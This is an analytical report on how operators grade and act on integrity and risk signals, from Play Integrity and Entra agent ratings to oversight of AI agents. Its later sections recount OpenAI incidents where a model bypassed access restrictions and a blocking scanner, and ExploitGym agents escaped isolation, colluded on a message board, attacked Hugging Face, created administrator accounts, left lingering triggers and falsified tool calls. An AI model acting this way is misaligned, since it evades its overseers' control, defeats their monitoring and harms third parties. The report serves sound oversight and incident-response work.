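Supervisors of agents have some advantages over the students, because they can look at the evidence and prevent problems before an alarm appears. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also set limits in advance, plan work with the agent and review the results afterwards. But some of their shortcuts are risky, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code is correct.

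### What to show a person and what to automate

A verifier can keep as many grades as its software can use, but a person should probably see only one or two kinds of alert, each requiring a different response. Software can collect the weaker warnings and send one alert when together they justify action.

The wording should also make the right response clear. In the four-stage plant experiment, the weaker warning described the molecular weight as "potentially too high", and participants almost always ignored it. A clerk who knows only that ten out of eleven warnings are false may ignore them too. A more useful message would be: "This payment would go to an account that is not in the supplier register. Check the number with the supplier before approving it." Software outside the agent should supply these details, since a hijacked agent could describe the payment misleadingly. If the check produced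 no verdict, the message should state that and not imply that the agent did something suspicious.

Firm failures should take effect without a person's approval. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, propose blocking forbidden actions first, allowing low-risk actions automatically, and sending only the rest to a person. Their proposal is untested, but Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence for automatic blocking. When their monitor blocked both violations and actions with too little evidence to judge, the rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with slight interference with harmless tasks.

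Software should also act on a warning when the response causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as holding one payment or temporarily blocking access to the archive. The clerk can then decide whether to lift the restriction. If nobody answers, the payment should stay on hold, so that a busy clerk doesn't approve it by default.

The clerk's time is best spent on questions the software can't answer. If the invoice agent suddenly opens several hundred files, for example, software can cut off its access at once, but the clerk may know that somebody started the quarterly reconciliation that morning. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people wanted some checks during a task, but one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

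## Graded verdicts in services already in use

Developers of Android apps have had graded integrity verdicts for years, and have had to choose responses that affect their customers. Google introduced its current service, the Play Integrity API, in 2022 to replace SafetyNet. A bank's app, for example, can ask for a verdict before its user makes a transfer. In the terms used for agents, the phone is the attester, which supplies the evidence; Google is the verifier, which appraises it; and the bank's server is the relying party, which decides what to do.

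### Labels for a phone

A phone can receive up to three labels, one for each set of criteria it meets. Google's *Integrity verdicts* sets different criteria for newer and older versions of Android.

| Label | Android 13 and later | Android 12 and earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Everything the device label needs, plus security updates to every part of the system within the last year | Hardware-backed proof that the phone started up intact |
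| Device | Hardware-backed proof that the bootloader is locked and the system is a certified manufacturer's version | Hardware-backed proof where the phone can supply it, otherwise software checks |
| Basic | Proof from a key that Google vouches for; the bootloader may be unlocked and the system unverified | Basic system checks |
| No label | Signs of attack or compromise, or an emulator that fails Google's checks | The same |

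The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system, and an owner who unlocks it can install a different system. Hardware-backed proof relies on a key stored in the phone's protected hardware, so software on the phone can't easily forge the proof.

By default, an app receives only the device label, which is either present or absent, and developers have to opt in to get the other two. Google's sample code also tests for the device label alone, so a developer who copies it gets a binary check, as with the sample policy for EAR.

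The meaning of a blank field depends on the field. If the field for device labels is blank, the phone met none of the criteria. If the field for apps that might be capturing the screen is blank, Google did not evaluate that risk, perhaps because the phone was too untrustworthy or its copy of the Play Store was out of date. These two causes need different remedies, but a blank field does not distinguish between them. AR4SI's none tier has the same problem.

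### A label that changed its meaning

The stricter criteria for Android 13 and later took effect in May 2025. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimated that strong labels would become about 14.5% less common on those phones, mainly because of the new rule on updates, and that each of the other two labels would become about 0.4% less common.

According to Android Authority (2025), Google made the change for all developers without requiring any work from them. Based on Google's average, an app that required the strong label would have started refusing about one in seven of the newer phones it had previously accepted, even though neither the app's policy nor the phones had changed. Google (2024) had advised developers to have a fallback for users without the strong label. It has also warned that the one-year rule might change again, so an owner who ties a response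 to a grade needs to know when the verifier redefines it.

The change also made the labels harder to compare. A phone on Android 12 can have the strong label after years without an update, while a phone on Android 14 gets only the device label if its last update was 13 months ago. An app that uses only the labels would rank the Android 12 phone higher. Google therefore puts the two phones in the same tier and offers the Android version as an extra field.

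Since the change, Google has also altered verdicts automatically in more situations, such as when a phone makes too many requests or someone has compromised its key. If hardware evidence is temporarily unavailable, Google can issue a temporary verdict based on other signals. Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* describes prompts inside an app that help users fix the cause of a bad verdict. Much as with the quarantine for office laptops, the person holding the phone can often make the repair.

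### Google's advice to developers

Google lets developers decide how to respond to each label. Its *Overview of the Play Integrity API* tells them to begin with three baseline checks: that the answer matches the request, that the app is unmodified, and that the user got it from Google Play. If a phone passes these, the developer can use the labels to decide how far to trust it.

Google's example has four responses: allow, allow with limits, allow with limits after a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from bots), and deny. Google says attackers find a range of responses harder to imitate than a plain yes or no. This reason differs from the argument about expected losses, though both favour a middle action. Google also suggests asking for more proof of identity when a less trusted phone creates an account, or putting less trusted phones together on one server of a multiplayer game, which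 limits the harm from cheating without anybody having to decide who is cheating.

For sensitive actions, Google prefers a challenge to a refusal. If another app could be recording the screen, a bank might ask the user to close that app before making a transfer. Google also advises developers to plan for outages of the service and to collect verdicts for a while before acting on them, so they can estimate how many users a rule would affect.

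Two further signals address a weakness in the labels. An attacker can obtain good verdicts from a genuine phone and pass them to bots running elsewhere. Google reports how often the app requested verdicts on that phone in the last hour, in four levels that range from 10 or fewer to more than 50 for ordinary requests. A developer can also store three yes-or-no values about a phone, which could record earlier abuse and remain after the user reinstalls the app or resets the phone.

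### How apps use the labels

Many operators turn the labels into a single cut-off. Google's reference pages for Firebase App Check, a service that screens requests to an app's server, list a setting for the minimum device level. Veridium's *Device Integrity* describes a login product whose owner lists the acceptable labels. Sharma's *Understanding Google's Play Integrity API Changes* explains to an app's users that the device label determines whether their phone meets the requirements.

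The mobile game Ingress has a less strict requirement. Ingress' *Updating our Google Play Integrity API settings* announced that the game would check for the basic label and the Android version. Its operator is mainly concerned with bots and cheats, so it can accept phones that a bank might refuse. Because Google's verdict is graded, each of these operators can set its own threshold, as in the example of the archive and the payment service.

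Bitdefender's *Device Integrity checking mechanism* describes an exception, a security product that keeps the grades separate. It reports three different events depending on a phone's labels and rates a phone with no label as critical.

These examples don't show what is typical. In *AttestLens*, the largest independent study, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) searched the code of 125,421 apps that they downloaded in April 2025. About 90% contained neither Play Integrity nor SafetyNet. Of 7,323 apps containing Play Integrity's code, about a third had it only in components written by other companies, such as login services. The developers of those apps may never have chosen a response to any label.

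MacDonald and Herwig looked for code that requests a verdict, so their study doesn't show what an app's server does with the answer. But 75.8% of the banking apps with code for either service still had only SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either didn't need the verdict for their main functions or carried on without one, in which case every device passed the check.

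*SafetyNOT* (Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi, 2021), an earlier study, found similar problems in apps that used SafetyNet. None of the 62 apps it examined used SafetyNet's verdicts fully correctly. In 32 of them, the phone itself checked the result, so an attacker who controlled the phone could change it. Twenty of the 62 failed to handle errors, which let them continue without a verdict.

SafetyNet returned two yes-or-no values, one stricter than the other, so an app could treat phones that passed only the looser test as a middle group. Ten restaurant apps used a shared library that read only the looser value and stopped the app if it was false. In all ten, the library therefore treated the middle group the same as phones that passed both tests.

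### Sound phones that fail

The best-known complaint about Play Integrity comes from the GrapheneOS project, which makes a version of Android built for security and privacy. GrapheneOS runs with a locked bootloader and checks at start-up that nobody has altered the system. But Google hasn't certified it, so a phone running it can get the basic label at most. A phone can also get that label when its owner or an attacker has taken full control of the system.

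GrapheneOS claims in Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* that its system is far more secure than those Google accepts, and that the checks exist to keep out competitors. It also complains that Google Pay doesn't work on GrapheneOS but works on phones that haven't had a security update for over a decade, according to Punto Informatico's *GrapheneOS*. GrapheneOS has an obvious interest in making these claims, but Google's own criteria support part of its argument. The device label requires certification but no recent update, so an app that relies on it can reject an uncertified phone with current security updates and still accept a certified phone that lacks them.

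Google also has a reasonable case. Android Authority's *Sorry, custom ROM fans* quotes Shawn Willden, a Google engineer who works on Android's hardware security: "If it's not an official OS, we have to assume it's bad." A verifier can't distinguish a careful alternative from a malicious one if it doesn't recognise the system. Willden was open to certifying outside systems but thought they had too few users to justify the work.

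A more specific check settles this dispute where a middle grade can't, because the basic label covers both kinds of phone. A bank can use the phone's hardware to check which key signed the operating system, then compare it with the keys that GrapheneOS publishes. According to IlSoftware.it's *GrapheneOS rompe il muro delle banche*, six to eight banking companies have made changes to admit GrapheneOS, covering about 12 apps. These banks can keep a pass-or-fail rule and approve one more system, as the owner of the invoice agent could register the currency converter.

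The same report gives the project's estimate that about 90% of banking apps already work on GrapheneOS. Some banks may use the labels leniently, but many may not check them at all, since only about 2.5% of the banking apps in MacDonald and Herwig's sample contained Play Integrity.

Someone still has to decide which systems belong on the list. A group of European phone companies is building an alternative called UnifiedAttestation, in which members would check and certify one another's systems. Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?* reports that GrapheneOS opposes this as well, because phone makers would again approve their own products.

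### Risk ratings for agents in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra, which controls sign-ins for companies, has a component called ID Protection that gives AI agents graded ratings for the risk that somebody has compromised their identity. An agent needs a token from Entra before it can use a protected service, and another component, Conditional Access, decides whether to issue it.

According to Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents*, the ratings are based on anomalous behaviour specific to agents. AdminDroid, a trade blog, lists compromised identities, stolen tokens and suspicious behaviour as reasons for a high rating. These signals mostly concern how an agent uses its account. If a hidden instruction made the invoice agent pay the wrong supplier through its usual services, its sign-ins might look normal.

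The person who writes a Conditional Access policy chooses which risk levels trigger it (*Setup Risk-Based Conditional Access for Entra Agents*). Microsoft provides a template that blocks agents rated high risk. A rating has no effect unless a policy uses it, and Microsoft warns that without a policy, Entra allows every token request from an agent.

Microsoft Entra offered few responses for agents. In March 2026, Microsoft listed blocking as the only control of its kind for agent identities. Entra can ask a human user for a second proof of identity when a sign-in looks doubtful, but an agent working alone signs in automatically and has no phone on which to confirm a code. AdminDroid later wrote that Entra could allow, block or challenge an agent's request, but its description also covered agents working for a signed-in user, who could presumably answer the challenge.

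Google's middle responses, such as a CAPTCHA or a request to close another app, have the same limitation because they rely on a person holding the phone. For an autonomous agent, the middle response has to be one that software can impose, such as a lower payment limit, or one that a supervisor can answer.

Because blocking is the only restriction, the risk levels let an owner choose the threshold at which to block an agent. As with the AR4SI results, the owner may be able to create an intermediate response by combining two binary policies. One could block an agent with a lower risk rating from the payment service, and the other could block a high-risk agent from everything.

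A policy based on the rating blocks new tokens for as long as the rating stays high, so somebody needs the authority and evidence to correct a wrong rating. The company should also find out how long existing tokens keep working, since blocking new ones might not stop an agent that is already signed in.

Another problem is that a policy for agent identities doesn't cover an agent that has its own user account, and vice versa. PowerDMARC, a security vendor, points out that agents acting with a person's permissions need separate controls for that person. For example, a policy for agent identities wouldn't cover the invoice agent if it worked under the clerk's account.

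Microsoft rates the policy's effect on users as low, reasoning that it blocks only agents that behave anomalously and leaves legitimate ones alone. This assumes that legitimate agents never behave anomalously, but quarterly reconciliation is legitimate work that is also anomalous. PowerDMARC more cautiously advises running the policy in report-only mode first and looking for false alarms.

It isn't entirely clear whether these features have left preview, when Microsoft may still change a product substantially. Microsoft described the whole agent identity platform as a preview in March 2026 and still used that label for Conditional Access for agents in June. The set-up guide still labelled the agent risk condition a preview in July. By August, AdminDroid, a trade blog, was describing paid licences and assuring customers that settings from "the preview versions" would continue to work. That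 implies general availability but isn't an official announcement, so a buyer should confirm it with Microsoft.

### Allow, hold, block and kill

Some newer products control each action instead of the agent's sign-in. Sysdig AI Defense, generally available since November 2026, can allow an action, hold it for a person's approval or block it before it finishes. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, the product can also kill the process if a forbidden action gets past the block. Killing the process is a backup for a failed block, whereas AEGIS uses termination for the worst violations.

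The severity Sysdig's product assigns depends partly on what the agent's credentials give access to. Reading a password for a test system counts as noise, while reading the key to a company's live systems counts as an incident. The verdicts differ because the second could lead to more harm, even though an agent might read both in exactly the same way.

Policies start in alert mode, and each company decides when to switch to enforcement. Sysdig also records activity in the operating system's kernel and claims that a compromised agent can't tamper with this record. The announcement gives no figures for how often harmless actions are held or how often people approve held actions that turn out to be harmful. Without those figures, a buyer can't tell whether holds prevent harm or only add prompts to click through.

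### Missing outcome data

Google says that apps using Play Integrity have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps, according to 9to5Google's *Google updating the Play Integrity API to work faster* (2024). The comparison doesn't show that Play Integrity caused the difference, because developers who adopt it may take more care in other ways. MacDonald and Herwig found that 86.0% of banking apps that used Play Integrity also checked whether the phone's owner had taken full control of the system, compared with 51.6% of those that didn't use it. The 80% figure also combines every way of using the labels, so it can't show whether limits work better than refusal.

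Complaints reveal wrongful rejections more readily than wrongful acceptances. A customer whose uncompromised phone fails the check knows at once and may post about it. When an app accepts a compromised phone, the victim may never learn which label the phone had. The public argument over GrapheneOS therefore shows that strict cut-offs exclude some legitimate users, but not whether preventing fraud justifies excluding them.

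To choose a response to the basic label, a bank needs to know what proportion of phones with only that label are later involved in fraud. It could then work out thresholds from its own costs, as the company did for the invoice agent. Google's guidance ranks the labels but doesn't give these proportions. The bank could collect verdicts without enforcing them, as Google advises, to see how common each label is, and then match the labels with later reports of fraud.

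A bank could test two responses to phones that have only the basic label by randomly giving some a low transfer limit and refusing the others. After a few months, it would compare the money lost to fraud with the legitimate business lost in each group. An owner of AI agents could do the same with warnings, randomly choosing whether to hold a single payment or suspend the whole agent. Compromised agents may be too rare for one company to measure fraud losses this way, but it would soon learn how much legitimate work each response interrupts.

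## What incidents show about restriction, suspension and shutdown

Two cases that OpenAI described in 2026 provide some evidence of how companies respond to warnings about their own agents. In one, OpenAI suspended a model and later let it return under closer monitoring. In the other, it restarted a test after a quick repair, and hundreds of agents then attacked another company.

### A suspension and a restricted return

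OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company was trying out in limited internal use. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to an internal chat service. The public rules of the contest it was working on required posting them on a public website, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cited it.

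In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then bypassed the scanner and was open about doing so, both to the user and in its reasoning. The scanner's verdict was correct, but it applied only to a single action. A blocked action is also evidence about the agent, so the company could have restricted or suspended the agent before its next attempt.

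OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects a possible attempt by the model to bypass a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The user wants the task finished, so they may be too willing to resume it.

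Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company rated the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine. If the company rated it low because it timed out, the rating is a poor guide to what the same command would do next time.

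Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention. It doesn't report how long the pause lasted, what share of bad actions the monitor caught or how often the monitor interrupted harmless work. The case is good evidence that a company can suspend a model and then restore access with restrictions, but weak evidence about how well those restrictions work.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

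In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Many bypassed the isolation and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings. The table lists what people or monitoring tools noticed at the time, not what investigators found later.

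| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An internal software store failed after heavy use, and responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it | OpenAI took the store offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
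| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by unidentified agents | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests after 5 hours and 34 minutes |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, which are different faults. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, and responders found that agents were using the store as a message board, but they chose the mildest response and let the run continue. When the leaders responsible for incidents dealt with the failure on 5 July, they still didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered.

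The responders' choice on 27 June was harder to avoid at the time than it seems in hindsight. An agent taking a hacking test often looks like an attacker, so scanning alone is a soft warning indicator. A written limit on which machines each agent could contact would have made the decision easier, because any scan beyond that limit would have been a firm failure.

The response on 5 July was a restriction. OpenAI closed the routes the agents had used but soon gave similar agents similar tasks, and some of them reached the internet again less than a day after the tests resumed. By the earlier cost tables, this restriction left most of the possible loss in place. OpenAI does not describe checking the agents' behaviour before this restart, though it had replayed past failures before letting the long-running model return.

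The delay on 19 July also led to harm. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents were reading 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as keys for its security software. Just over two hours after that, an agent created a new administrator account.

The test continued on 27 June because OpenAI's staff were unsure, and the company has since changed its procedure. The most severe alerts now page responders at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also developing a graded scheme that ties kinds of behaviour to set responses, and software to end a test if nobody answers the page.

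A response within thirty minutes would have been fast enough on 19 July but too slow on 11 July. Agents obtained internal data from Hugging Face three minutes after uploading a malicious file, and the company's credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. Only software can hold actions that quickly. OpenAI says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. That would have helped only if the responders had then stopped the test, and two weeks earlier they had decided not to stop it.

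### One agent or seven hundred

Three outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

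A separate verdict on each agent could have caught much of this. Each agent was supposed to work alone on one assigned flaw, so using another agent's stolen credentials was a violation regardless of what the other 699 were doing. OpenAI already offers customers a reviewing model but had not used it in the test. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, that model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it was shown.

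Judging each agent separately would still have hidden the scale of the activity. The agents sent messages by creating oddly named folders in a software store, an act that looks trivial on its own. They also divided up the work. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

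Sharing also makes a missed action more harmful. Even a guard that catches 99% of attempts at a dangerous step would almost certainly miss at least one of 700 independent attempts, and the agent that succeeds can then send the method to the other agents. A verifier therefore needs to compare agents as well as examine each one. The AEGIS prototype has an alert intended to catch this pattern, which triggers when one agent writes to a place that another soon reads.

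Whether any model had ever solved a task was also a useful, though not conclusive, warning sign. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have watched agents more closely on the unsolved tasks from the start, or left those tasks out.

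### Who wrote the accounts

Almost everything known about the response comes from OpenAI. OpenAI also set the scope of the outside investigation, which excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. The period it covered ended on 13 July, six days before OpenAI began stopping the tests. METR had earlier called for broader investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine which safeguards were active and whether the developer's countermeasures address the cause.

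Wijk and colleagues took no payment and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. But they had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found errors in its analysis, expect that others remain, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

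The accounts also differ on whether agents falsified records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool calls that agents had falsified, mostly as small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may describe different logs.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. These could show what the agents did to Hugging Face but not what OpenAI's staff knew or decided.

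Public reports are also a biased sample. A company has to explain an attack on somebody else, but it has little reason to publish a report about an agent that it suspended for an hour and found to be sound. The reports therefore can't show how often a strict rule would have interrupted harmless work. They also can't show what a different response would have achieved. If OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, it might have prevented the attack, or it might have repaired one fault and restarted ExploitGym, as it did a week later.

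### How far a response should spread

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped far more than the agents it had caught. It blocked ExploitGym from running and at first cut outbound network access for every workload in that research environment. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it.

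These steps dealt with different possible causes. A response should extend to the other agents that share the failure's probable cause, which may not be the agents that the failed one started.

| Probable cause | Other agents to include |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a document | Those that read the document or used the failed agent's output |
| A stolen credential | Those that use the credential |
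| A fault in the environment | Those running in the same kind of environment |
| The model's own behaviour | Those running the same model or one derived from it |
| A shared message channel | Those that read the channel |

The message board is an example of the last row. Of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. Given the figures in the first table, a company that knew this would have terminated every agent on the board without waiting for each to misbehave. OpenAI could learn that percentage only afterwards, but even a guess of 30% would have justified termination.

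The cause is usually uncertain. Suppose a company runs 50 agents on one model and catches one sending money to a fraudster. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is at fault, in which case 90% of the other agents would do the same. Each of the others then has about a 9% chance of being compromised, so the company should restrict them. Suppose it then examines a second agent and finds that it has done the same thing. If that would happen only 1 time in 1,000 when the model is not at fault, the chance that the model is at fault rises to 99%, and the company should terminate the rest.

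Stopping 50 agents can cost more than 50 times as much as stopping one, because no other agent is left to pay the suppliers. Ordering a fleet-wide stop is much easier if the company has a fallback, such as clerks or an earlier version of the model that can take over.

The same model may also be dangerous in one setting and acceptable in another. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack but remained available afterwards, and the outside researchers used it for their analysis. OpenAI found in experiments that its customer software and standing instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. The figure is preliminary and OpenAI sells the product, but if it holds, it was reasonable to stop the test setting and leave the product running.

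### What termination has to include

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, apparently without anyone intending to contain an attack. The remaining agents still had the shared credentials, and about 23 hours later they downloaded Hugging Face's source code.

Ending a run therefore leaves a lot behind. The table gives examples from July and the equivalent for the invoice agent.

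| What can outlast the agent | In the July incident | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The software store issued access tokens valid for a year | Revoke every key the agent held or could have read |
| Other running programs | Responders ended six sets of programs that agents had started | Stop its subagents, and any they started |
| Queued work | Agents set triggers that sent out information after their own runs had ended | Cancel scheduled payments and unsent emails |
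| Changes to systems | Agents had created 22 administrator accounts | Check new payees and edited supplier records |
| Material stored elsewhere | Agents kept files in an account at another company | Ask the other company to preserve and then remove them |

What agents leave behind can also help an agent that had nothing to do with the original failure. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator rights. Other agents had replaced a trusted file in the store with their own, which would have run the next time a test loaded it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test did.

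An agent may stop with work half finished. If the invoice agent has paid 12 of 30 suppliers, the company needs to know which 12 before a clerk or a new agent continues. The company should copy the logs and the agent's state before deleting anything, as OpenAI did with the storage from the store it took offline on 5 July.

The order of these steps also matters. If the company ends the run first, copied credentials still work, but if it revokes the credentials first, the agent may notice and look for others. When some of the July agents lost their access, one considered creating a new token but decided to wait. Software outside the agent should therefore cut the agent's network access, revoke its credentials and stop its run as close to the same time as possible.

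A company should treat a termination as unconfirmed until it has searched for anything still running. OpenAI's staff had reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found another version still running with little traffic.

### Practising a stand-down

A company can find such gaps before an incident by running a stand-down drill, in which it orders a group of sound agents to stop and checks what keeps running. For the invoice agent, it would record the time from the order to the last action, then try each old credential and look for subagents, scheduled payments and half-finished changes. It would then restart the agents to test whether it can restore the right permissions without paying anyone twice.

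The drill is more informative if the people running it first hide some harmless items, such as a spare subagent or a scheduled email to themselves. The share of these items that the responders find gives an estimate of how much they would miss. Finding all of ten hidden items is encouraging but still compatible with missing up to about 26% of such items in general.

The company should vary the timing of its drills, because a drill on a quiet Sunday won't show what happens when the order arrives minutes before the noon payments. Sound agents don't hide copies of themselves or look for new credentials, so a good result shows only that the company's tools work on cooperative agents. To test the tools against resistance, the company needs a simulated attacker in an isolated copy of the system.

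### A legal power to shut AI down

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would apply to companies that offer others a system trained with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

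The bill also describes a response ladder, which the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider requiring but does not have to require. The responses would escalate with the severity and immediacy of the risk, from slowing a system to disabling a capability, suspending the system and shutting it down. The ladder also includes moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a proportionate response. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, confirm that it had complied, and submit to a check. An appeal wouldn't delay the order, and defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The bill doesn't require drills, so the first full test of a company's shutdown might come during an emergency.

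The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes a supporter who argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. OpenAI's experience supports the concern. The company owned the systems and wanted them stopped, but it found the last running version of the model family ten days after its first steps to stop the tests.

However, there are good reasons not to rely on this power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the decision would belong to the Trump administration, which some people may not trust to use it well. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of how businesses that depend on a model would be affected. The power might also come too late, because the Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred. Warnings like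 those in May and June wouldn't be enough. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The Kill Switch Act might not apply to the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents within structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that the Act would still apply because the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, after which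 it would need to be reintroduced.

A shutdown order also requires knowing whom to order. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI's public account followed five days later. During the attack, no official could have known which company to order to stop. Hugging Face could end the agents' access without knowing whose they were, and did so on 13 July by revoking credentials and locking the agents out of its systems.
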